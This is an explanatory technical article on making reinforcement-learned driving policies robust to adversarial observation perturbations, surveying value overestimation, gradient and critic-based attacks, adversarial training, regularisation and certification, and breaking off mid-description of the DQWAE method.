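# Making reinforcement-learned driving policies robust to worst-case value predictions

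## How a driving policy relies on predicted values

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions bring higher rewards. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and engineers have used it in simulators to teach programs lane keeping, steering and braking. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a control action. Here the policy is a neural network.

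In many of these methods, a network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and the policy favours the action with the highest estimate. The car's safety therefore depends on the accuracy of these estimates, and a change in the camera image too small for a person to notice can be enough to give a dangerous action the highest one. One group of remedies deliberately exposes the policy to such errors during training. How much protection this gives depends a good deal on how the worst case is defined.

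### The driving task as a decision process

In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning With Noise Compensation by Autoencoder*, Ohashi, Nakanishi and colleagues (2021) simulate a car on a street that bright pedestrians cross at random. The program driving the car can steer 9° left, go straight or steer 9° right. Its only input is the last four 84-by-84-pixel frames from a camera on the car. It earns a reward of 1 for every step, and the run ends after 500 steps or as soon as the car hits a pedestrian or leaves the street.

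The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states $s$ of the world, the available actions $a$, the probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching a next state $s'$, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is one reason for feeding in four frames, since a single frame does not show which way a pedestrian is walking.

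The policy should maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which is lower than usual but convenient, driving safely for a very long time is worth 10, while two more rewarded steps before a crash are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The Kyoto task has no separate penalty for hitting someone, so a collision lowers the return only because the rewards stop.

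The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which for a policy that always picks one definite action reads

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\,\right].$$

The value of steering left now is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the state the car reaches next. After each step, the classic Q-learning algorithm computes a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and moves its old estimate of this value a little way towards it. If the estimate for "left" is 6, the step earns a reward of 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate to 6.22. Because the target itself contains an estimate, an error in one state spreads to the states that lead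 to it.

### From predictions to steering

A deep Q-network (DQN) suits a task with a few discrete actions. The network takes in an image and outputs one Q-value per action, and the car takes the action with the largest value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the two techniques that keep DQN training stable. The first is a target network, a copy of the main network that is updated only periodically and supplies the $Q$ inside the target. The second is a replay memory, which stores past transitions for training to sample at random. Earlier versions of the policy collected most of these transitions, so the method is off-policy.

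Real steering angles and pedal positions are continuous, so a DQN would have to solve an optimisation problem at every time step to find the action with the highest value. Discretising the actions does not scale. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that a robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 2,187 actions. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), uses two networks. The actor $\mu(s)$ is the policy and outputs the action directly. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates values and learns from the target $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, where $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slowly changing copies of the two networks and $s'$ is the next state. Training uses the critic's gradient to adjust the actor's parameters so that its action moves in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

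Lillicrap and colleagues tried DDPG on the racing game TORCS, with steering, acceleration and braking as actions. Some training runs produced policies that completed a circuit, while others never learned to drive sensibly. Driving researchers still adopted DDPG. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several applications in simulators such as CARLA, and notes DDPG's instability and tendency to overestimate Q-values.

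A DQN chooses an action at every step while driving by comparing its value estimates. DDPG uses its critic's estimates only during training, to teach the actor, which then drives without them. A bad estimate can therefore immediately cause a DQN car to choose the wrong action, but it affects a DDPG car only through what the actor learned from it.

For such a car, "worst-case value" can refer to an estimate that is wrong even on a clean image, a change in the image that distorts a good estimate, or the return the car actually earns under the strongest attack. Methods that address one of these often do not address the others.

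### Estimates that are wrong on a clean image

Learned values are always somewhat off, and taking their maximum turns random errors into systematic overestimation. Suppose all three steering actions are truly worth 5 and the network's estimates are 5.5, 5.5 and 4. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum, which goes into the target, is half a point too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if $m$ actions share the same true value and the estimates are correct on average with mean squared error $C$, the largest estimate exceeds the truth by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever the source of the errors. In the example, $C$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 3, so the bound is exactly half a point.

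Overestimating every value by the same amount would be harmless, because the ranking of actions would not change. In practice, the overestimation varies from state to state, and updates spread it to other states. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions on six Atari games with the returns its policies obtained. The predictions ended up consistently too high, even though the games are deterministic and so should have been an easy case. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

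To reduce overestimation bias, Double DQN uses the main network to select the best next action and the target network to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the bias as only partly mitigated.

Actor-critic methods take no explicit maximum, so one might hope that they escape. They do not. The actor climbs the critic's estimates, and where the critic has an accidental bump, the actor climbs the bump. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove this under mild assumptions and then measured it in DDPG on two simulated walking robots, comparing average predictions over 10,000 states with the actual returns of 1,000 episodes. The overestimation was plain. The Double DQN trick did little, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. Fujimoto and colleagues instead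 train two critics and use the lower estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i(s', \mu'(s')).$$

TD3 can underestimate the value of an action. The paper that introduced it calls this far preferable to overestimating it, because the policy avoids underrated actions and the error does not spread. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) uses both DDPG and TD3 for continuous actions in driving.

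The minimum in TD3 guards against noise in the critics. It does not provide robustness against bad sensor data, because the formula does not account for slight changes in the camera image.

### A pedestrian and a perturbation of 0.1

An observation perturbation changes what the policy receives without changing the real state of the world. Dirt on a lens or an attacker can cause one. To see how it affects predictions, suppose a car meets a pedestrian and a single number $x$, with $|x| \le 0.1$, represents the whole perturbation. The table gives the network's predicted value for each action. The predictions without a perturbation are exactly right, so there is no estimation error.

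| Action | Predicted value | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.05$ | $x = 0.1$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $8 - 20x$ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Straight | $2 + 60x$ | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Right | $7.5 - 5x$ | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7 | 7.5 |

With a clean image, the car steers left. At $x = 0.1$, "straight" goes from having the lowest predicted value to the highest, so the car drives on towards the pedestrian. The pedestrian has not moved, and going straight is still worth 2.

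The effect of $x$ changes in steps. Up to about 0.033, the car still swerves left. Between 0.033 and 0.085 it swerves right instead and loses half a point. Above 0.085 it takes the dangerous action, going straight on, and the loss jumps to 6 points. A negative $x$ only strengthens the preference for left. Random noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 would send the car straight on about 8% of the time, while someone who chose $x$ deliberately could do so every time. A monitor that checked only the top prediction would miss the change, because that prediction is 8 before and after.

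### The return under the strongest attack

The true values in the table assume that the car gets a clean image at every later step, but an attacker may alter those images too. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this with a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary $\nu$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the policy a state $\nu(s)$ chosen from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy selects its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

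In their experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which each component is within $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, of its true value. They give the example of a car that navigates by GPS. Its reported position is off by an amount within the sensor's normal error, and the car hits a wall when it makes a left turn that would have been possible from the reported position.

For a fixed policy, the value under the most harmful permitted adversary satisfies its own Bellman equation:

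$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

Only the policy uses the false state $\hat s$, while transitions and rewards use the true $s$. This $\tilde V$ is the worst-case value in the strict sense, meaning the policy's expected return under the most harmful adversary that the budget allows. In the pedestrian example, one attack lowers the car's expected return from 8 to 2, and further attacks can only leave it there or lower it further.

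Clean performance, the return of a policy when nothing is perturbed, can be a poor guide to this number. Zhang and colleagues build a toy world of three states in which the best ordinary policy earns the maximum reward at every step. An adversary that shows it the wrong state each time reduces its total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random earns some reward in either case, because it ignores its observations. The best policy in a clean world therefore need not be the best under attack. In some state-adversarial processes, no single policy is best in every state.

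The definition leaves out changes to the world, such as an icy road or a heavier load, which researchers model with uncertain transition probabilities. It also differs from ordinary partial observability, where observation errors follow fixed probabilities and are not chosen to cause harm.

Zhang and colleagues then bound the damage by how far the policy's actions shift within the budget, and turn the bound into a regularisation term, a penalty in the training loss. But keeping actions steady solves only part of the problem. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) distinguish weakness caused by a network whose output changes abruptly from weakness caused by the environment. In their example, a valley has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but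 the wide one is wiser in fog. Smoothing the policy's actions at the edge of the narrow bridge cannot make it choose the other route.

### Computing the perturbation

An adversary facing a real image has thousands of pixels to choose from, and the standard shortcut is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers with an argument about linear functions. If an output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The Kyoto car's four frames contain 28,224 pixel values. With an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.001 per pixel, the output would move by 2.8. Neural networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same recipe to work:

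$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $J$ is the training loss of a network with parameters $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct label. One gradient computation suffices.

A policy's inputs have no correct labels, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assume that the policy is good and treat its preferred action as the label. For a DQN, they first convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, because picking the action with the largest Q-value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

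In the pedestrian example, the softmax at $x = 0$ assigns 62% to left, 38% to right and about 0.15% to straight. The slope of the loss is positive, so FGSM sets $x$ to +0.1, and the car goes straight. But nearly all of that slope comes from the probability of "right" rising relative to "left". The loss grows with any shift away from the preferred action, even a harmless one, so the attack steers the car into the pedestrian only by luck.

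Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, iterate the method with small steps, clipping after each one so that the total change stays within budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

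Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the permitted set around the original $x$. Four steps of 0.025 take the pedestrian example to the same 0.1, because the predictions there are straight lines. Iteration helps when the predictions curve, but it also makes the attack's success depend on details such as how the attacker chooses the label at each step. If the attacker relabels each time with the currently preferred action, the example gets stuck between 0.025 and 0.05, and the car never goes straight.

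Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found similar final losses, which suggests that gradient methods rarely miss a much stronger attack. Their evidence comes from image classification and does not rule out such an attack. A policy's return under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case value.

The same authors combine attack and defence in one problem, in which an inner maximisation finds the perturbation and an outer minimisation trains the network against it. Random noise is a weak substitute for the inner step. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed with FGSM. Training on such images cut the error rate for that kind of network to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

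All these formulas need the gradient of the network under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to that network. A black-box attacker doesn't, and commonly trains a substitute network, computes the perturbation on it, and relies on the perturbation transferring to the target. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on four Atari games, using policies from three training algorithms. In the white-box attacks, a budget of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1 often cut the score by at least half, although the altered images become identical to the originals when stored at ordinary 8-bit precision. DQN policies tended to suffer most. Perturbations computed on a substitute did less damage, especially when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered scores significantly in most games.

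Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road surface might confuse a lane-following car in the same way, but they did not test this. Among these early experiments, the closest physical evidence comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who printed perturbed images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction of the photographs still fooled the classifier, even though the researchers had not adjusted the perturbations for the camera.

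## Attacks guided by the value function

The gradient attack of Huang and colleagues only pushes a policy away from its preferred action, and in the pedestrian example the replacement was dangerous only by luck. A small change in the network's predictions can make the same attack much less harmful. Suppose the predicted value of "right" is $7.5 - 30x$ instead of $7.5 - 5x$. A negative $x$ is now the quickest way to make "left" less likely, because it raises the value of "right" relative to "left". FGSM sets $x$ to −0.1, the predictions become 10 for left, 10.5 for right and −4 for straight, and the car swerves right and loses half a point. At $x = +0.1$, which is within the same budget, the car would have hit the pedestrian.

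An attacker who wants the collision can find out which action to aim for, because the Q-values rank the actions from best to worst. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, build their attacks on this ranking. They define the worst action $a_w$ as the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state, and an attack as any perturbation that makes the policy more likely to take it. For discrete actions they turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and minimise

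$$J(s) = -\sum_i p_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s),$$

where $p_i$ is 1 for the worst action and 0 for all others. In the altered example, the log-probability of "straight" rises with $x$ at a rate of about 84, so the attack picks $x = +0.1$ and the car drives on.

The paper proves this loss optimal only under its own definition of an attack, since minimising $-\log \pi(a_w \mid s)$ is equivalent to maximising $\pi(a_w \mid s)$. That definition covers a single step and ignores what the car's new position makes possible later. Raising the probability of the worst action also doesn't hurt a DQN car unless that action becomes the most probable one. If the budget is too small for that, an attack might still be able to make the car choose a fairly bad action, but this loss doesn't target one.

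### Checking a perturbation before using it

Pattanaik and colleagues partly close this gap by testing several candidate false states. Their algorithm computes the direction in which the loss falls and samples several random step lengths along it. For each resulting false state $\hat s$, it finds the action the network would choose, then looks up that action's value in the true state $s$, because the car will carry it out there. It keeps the candidate whose action has the lowest value. With the original predictions in the pedestrian example, a candidate of 0.05 produces a right turn, worth 7.5, and a candidate of 0.09 produces "straight", worth 2, so the algorithm keeps 0.09.

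A simpler version of the attack tries random noise instead of following the gradient. One random draw sends the car into the pedestrian about 8% of the time, whereas the best of 20 draws does so about 80% of the time. This works because the example has only one number to perturb. In a camera image with thousands of pixels, random noise is unlikely to line up with the gradient.

The comparison of attacks used Double DQN policies on Cart-Pole, where a cart balances a pole, and Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The gradient attack with the value check lowered the reward most, followed by random noise with the value check. Both lowered it more than the attack of Huang and colleagues and more than a variant that followed the new gradient for the same number of steps and used the final state without checking its value. Random search with a check beat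 gradient descent without one, which suggests that the check mattered more than the gradient, at least in tasks whose states consist of a few numbers. The paper gives these results only as curves of normalised reward. Q-learning with radial basis functions, which build the value estimate from smooth bumps, withstood the attacks better than the neural networks did.

The check's reliability depends on how accurate the Q-values are. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought the Q-values close to optimal, but acknowledge that nobody has proved this in general for neural networks.

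### Training with the attack switched on

The same attack also serves as a training method. Pattanaik and colleagues first train a policy normally with Double DQN or DDPG, then continue training it under the gradient attack. At every step the policy receives the false state and chooses an action, and the simulator applies the action to the true state and returns the real reward. The algorithm's weight updates are unchanged. The false states lead the policy into bad situations, so its training data contain many more of them than usual.

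They tested the result on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah. Training ranged from 40,000 steps for Mountain Car to 2 million for Half-Cheetah, and the ordinary policies used for comparison trained for the same total number of steps. They then varied physical properties such as the mass of the cart and the length of the pole, with 100 episodes per setting and four random seeds. Adversarial training raised returns over a wide range of settings. In Mountain Car, it helped mostly when the engine was just strong enough, because both policies failed with a weaker engine and found the task easy with a stronger one. The three-page conference version, by Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2018), includes adversarial training results only for Mountain Car and Hopper.

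These tests support the claim that false observations during training help a policy cope with a changed body or engine, but none of them perturbs the trained policies' observations. The first thorough test of whether such training also protects against false observations went badly. Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG policies with the attack active on half of the steps and recorded the lowest return under five attacks. Adversarial training reduced this return from 606 to 41 for Hopper and from 142 to 31 for the four-legged Ant, but raised it slightly for the two-legged Walker2d, from 790 to 837. Training with the attack active on every step also reduced Hopper's return without an attack, from 3,302 to 973.

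*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks based on a critic's gradients as usually too weak to prepare a policy for stronger attacks. It follows up a 2020 paper by largely the same group that tried a defence that does not depend on choosing a harmful perturbation.

### How much return a perturbation can cost

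If the policy chooses the same actions whatever the adversary shows it, the adversary is powerless. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the clean value of a policy and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ for its worst-case value. Then

$$\max_{s}\left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha \, \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

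The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The published constant is $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right] R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

The proof treats the policy and its adversary as a single policy. A policy $\pi$ that receives $\nu(s)$ in place of $s$ behaves exactly like the policy $\pi'(a\mid s) = \pi(a \mid \nu(s))$ that receives the true state. The damage from the attack is therefore the difference in return between these two policies in the same ordinary decision process. A known theorem bounds this difference with one term for the rewards lost through different actions and another for the different states those actions lead to. Both terms shrink as the two policies' action distributions become more similar.

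The published constant is slightly too small. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose an attack gives the policy a 0.1% chance per step of taking an action that turns the current and all later rewards from +1 to −1. The expected loss is 0.198, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.182. The theorem cited in the proof divides the first term by $1-\gamma$, and restoring this factor gives $\alpha = 2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The method built on the bound does not depend on the exact constant.

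Even so, the bound gives little information about any particular car. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 200, but no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance stays below 0.05 in every state. At the more usual $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance must stay below 0.005. The bound is useful as a justification for penalizing this distance during training.

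### From the bound to a training penalty

A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the distance is 0 if the perturbation leaves that action in place and 1 if it does not. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a margin. If $a^*(s)$ is the preferred action on the clean observation and $c$ a small positive number, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*(s))\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

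The penalty stops falling once the preferred action's value exceeds every other action's by at least $c$ at every permitted $\hat s$. In the original pedestrian example, the worst point is $x = 0.1$, where "straight" has a value of 8 and "left" has a value of 6, so this state adds 2 to the penalty.

The penalty does not depend on how harmful the replacement action is. If the budget were only 0.05, the perturbation could turn "left" into "right" but never into "straight". The car could lose half a point at most, yet the penalty would still be positive. The penalty also trains the policy to keep its currently preferred action, even if that action is a mistake or a sensible driver who knew the sensor was unreliable would choose another. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a refined model that removes this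 second problem by permitting only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. Under that condition, the best ordinary policy is also the best one under attack. The condition would not hold in fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian.

DDPG needs another step, because its policy outputs one exact steering angle. Two different angles, however close, count as distributions that do not overlap, so the distance jumps to 1 at the slightest change. Zhang and colleagues imagine adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action. For small changes, the distance between the two blurred policies is proportional to $\|\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\|_2/\sigma$. With noise of 1°, a perturbation that moves the steering by 0.1° gives a total variation distance of about 0.04. Leaving out the constant factors, the penalty becomes

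$$\mathcal R_{\text{DDPG}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \|\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\|_2 .$$

A weight $\kappa$ sets its strength relative to the ordinary training loss.

Both penalties contain a maximum over all permitted observations, which training has to solve for repeatedly. For DDPG, plain gradient ascent cannot start from the clean observation, because the difference in actions is zero there and gives no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the steps, using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, but this search can miss the true maximum. They also offer convex relaxation, which replaces the network's non-linear units with looser constraints to compute an upper limit on the maximum. Lowering this limit is certain to lower the real maximum too. Convex relaxation raised training time for the Atari games from about 15 to 50 hours on one graphics card.

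Convex relaxation raised the lowest return of the DDPG policies under five attacks from 142 to 1,820 on Ant and from 606 to 1,202 on Hopper. Performance without attacks improved on Ant and fell by about 5% on Hopper. The figures for each method come from the agent with the median result among 11 training runs, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gains. How well the returns under attack measure worst-case value depends on how strong the five attacks are.

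### An attacker with a bad critic

With continuous actions, the attacker has no list of Q-values to rank, so Pattanaik and colleagues use the critic's gradient to move the observation in the direction that lowers $Q(\hat s, \pi(\hat s))$. Zhang and colleagues point out a flaw: this expression is the value of acting in the false state $\hat s$, but the car acts in the true one.

Suppose a policy follows another car and observes the gap between them. The critic correctly gives small gaps low values, so the gradient moves the false observation towards a smaller gap. The policy then brakes, which does little harm. A larger false gap would be dangerous because it makes the policy accelerate. The value check of Pattanaik and colleagues uses the correct quantity, $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$, but all its candidates have smaller gaps than the true state, so it can only select harmless ones.

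The corrected critic attack keeps the true state $s$ fixed inside the critic and changes only the observation that the actor receives:

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \hat s_k - \eta\,\mathrm{proj}\big[\nabla_{\hat s_k} Q(s, \pi(\hat s_k))\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and "proj" keeps the result within the budget. Zhang and colleagues found this form more successful, and *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) uses it too.

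With a perfect critic, the attack would aim for the reachable action with the lowest true value. A real critic is trained on the actions that earlier versions of the policy took, with some exploration noise. The attack relies on its estimates for actions that the policy would not normally take in that state, where the critic is extrapolating. For example, suppose perturbations can move a car's steering anywhere from 6° left to 6° right. Steering straight ahead has a true value of 8, 6° left has a value of 7, and 6° right hits a pedestrian and has a value of 2. If the training data contain only angles within 1° of straight ahead, the critic might estimate 5 for 6° left and 7.5 for 6° right. The attack then steers the car left, which loses one point instead of six, and the policy appears robust.

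DDPG adds a difficulty at the start of the attack because the actor has learned to choose actions near a peak of the critic's estimate. The slope there is close to zero unless the action is already at its limit, so small errors in the critic can determine the attack's initial direction.

The critic attack fits some algorithms even less well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, estimates the value of being in a state, $V(s)$, but not the value of individual actions. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack by searching for an observation with a low $V(\hat s)$. This brings back the problem with the gap between the cars, and they acknowledge that it does not match the setting.

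### Attacks that do not need the original critic

The robust Sarsa attack gives the attacker a critic of its own. During evaluation the policy no longer changes, so the attacker can run it, record what happens, and train a new network to predict the returns. Sarsa, an old learning algorithm, takes its name from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Zhang and colleagues add a second term to its loss:

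$$L = \sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 .$$

The first sum trains the network to predict returns. The second penalises sharp changes in value when the action changes slightly, for instance by 5% of its range. Without this penalty, the predicted value may have a narrow dip next to a good action, and the attack would follow the dip instead of the broad slope towards an action that is actually bad. The attacker trains critics with several values of $\lambda$, runs the corrected critic attack with each, and keeps the most damaging one.

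The smoothness term often makes the attack much stronger. On InvertedPendulum, another pole-balancing task, the attack with an ordinary Sarsa critic left a DDPG policy's return at 1,000, while the robust version cut it to 92. For PPO on Hopper, the return was 2,757 with the ordinary critic and 779 with the robust one. There were exceptions, such as Humanoid, where the ordinary critic reduced PPO's return to 716 and the robust one only to 1,036. Smoothing removes false dips in the critic's predictions, but it supplies no data about actions the policy never takes.

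The maximal action difference attack (MAD) searches for the permitted observation that changes the policy's output most, which for DDPG means maximising $\|\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\|^2$. It uses no critic, so a poor value estimate does not affect it, but it also does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In the steering example, 6° left and 6° right are equally good targets. MAD also maximises almost exactly the quantity that the training penalty minimises, so testing a regularised policy with MAD is very close to testing it on its own training objective.

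### What a failed attack proves

The table gives the average returns that Zhang and colleagues report over 50 episodes for policies trained without a defence. Lower returns mean a stronger attack. The last column shows results for an attack that combines robust Sarsa with MAD. The attack budget applies to normalised states.

| Policy and task | Budget | Clean | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
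|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

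The InvertedPendulum policy kept a perfect score under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and even the combined attack, but robust Sarsa showed, within the same budget, that the policy was not robust at all. PPO on Walker2d loses less than 1% under the critic attack and about 80% under robust Sarsa. A policy that withstands one attack, or several weak ones, is therefore not necessarily robust.

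The strongest attack can change with the environment or the policy, so an evaluation cannot rely on one attack chosen in advance. On Ant, the older critic attack does more damage than robust Sarsa. For Walker2d policies trained with the penalty and noisy gradient steps, the return was 2,224 under robust Sarsa but 1,210 under the critic attack. An evaluation without the critic attack would have reported 1,933, the return under the combined attack, and overrated this defence by more than 700 points.

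An attack sometimes raises a policy's return instead of lowering it. Li and colleagues report an adversarially trained Hopper policy that earned 2,101 on clean observations and 3,156 under the critic attack. Because the attack raised the return by half, it did not test the policy's robustness.

Robust Sarsa also underestimates the worst case. Later researchers trained a second agent to choose the perturbations, and Li and colleagues compared two such attackers with the older methods. One comes from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The other, PA-AD, comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which treats an attack on observations as a way of turning the policy into a different one. An undefended policy on Ant earned a return of 1,097 under robust Sarsa, but −1,398 and −3,107 under the two trained attackers. The penalty of Zhang and colleagues did not prevent such large drops.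 In the same comparison, their regularised PPO policy on Walker2d earned 5,029 under the critic attack and 2,775 under robust Sarsa, but only 997 under PA-AD.

A proof avoids the problem, where one is available. Convex relaxation can sometimes show that no observation within the budget changes a DQN's preferred action. In the Atari game Pong, with a budget of 1/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues proved this for every step their regularised policy took in the test episodes. The policy scored the maximum of 21 points, and no attack within that budget can lower its score from those starting conditions. They trained a second Pong policy with the same penalty but used PGD for the inner search. It also scored 21, both with and without a PGD attack, but they could not certify any of its actions.

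Such guarantees can lower a policy's score and leave many of its actions uncovered. On clean images, the fully certified policy for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, scored 30, while an ordinary DQN scored 34. In RoadRunner, neither 10-step nor 50-step PGD attacks noticeably lowered the score, but the proof covered only 47.5% of the actions. If just 20 uncertified steps allow two actions each, a full check has to follow more than a million possible sequences of actions.

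Neither paper tests road driving, and a continuous steering angle is harder to certify than a choice among a few discrete actions. For DDPG, the relaxation can only limit how far the action moves. On Hopper, with actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, this limit fell from 2.6 for the ordinary policy to 0.05 for the regularised one. Converting it into a limit on lost return would require knowing how a slightly different action changes the reward and the following states, and Zhang and colleagues leave that step open.

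## Training against the predicted worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues attacked their policies while the policies were acting, so the false observations also changed the experience the policies learned from. Ohashi and colleagues, the Kyoto and Honda researchers behind the pedestrian task, leave the car undisturbed while it drives. They perturb images only later, when the training program replays stored experience, and use the perturbed images to teach the network's first layers to filter out noise. To choose the noise, they train an extra network that predicts how badly things could go after each action.

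Ohashi and colleagues objected that the attack of Huang and colleagues treats the policy's preferred action as correct, when early in training it often isn't. If a half-trained policy prefers to drive straight at a pedestrian, pushing it away from that choice helps, and a network that learns to resist the push keeps its mistake. They therefore wanted an attack based on the action the network predicts is worst, rather than the one it predicts is best. A half-trained network can be wrong about the worst action too, and they did not measure which prediction becomes reliable sooner.

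### One encoder with three heads

A DQN has an encoder, which turns the four camera frames into an internal representation, and a head, which turns this representation into Q-values. Ohashi and colleagues attach two more heads to the same encoder. One reconstructs the camera image, and the other, the W-network, outputs a worst-case value for each action. They call the full system DQWAE and the version without the W-network DQAE.

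The encoder has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters. If the filters run without padding, as is usual in a DQN, they compress the 28,224 pixel values into 3,136 numbers. The Q-head and the W-head each have one layer of 512 units followed by one output per action. The reconstruction head mirrors the encoder.

The Q-head learns from clean images with the ordinary target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The reconstruction head works on a perturbed image $\hat s$ and has to produce the clean one:

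$$L_{AE} = \lVert s - g(f(\hat s)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the head. A network trained in this way is a denoising autoencoder. To reconstruct the clean image well, it has to discard the perturbation and keep the rest of the picture. The Q-head reads the same representation, so it should receive less noise as well. The complete training loss is

$$L = L_Q + \lambda_1 L_{AE} + \lambda_2 L_W ,$$

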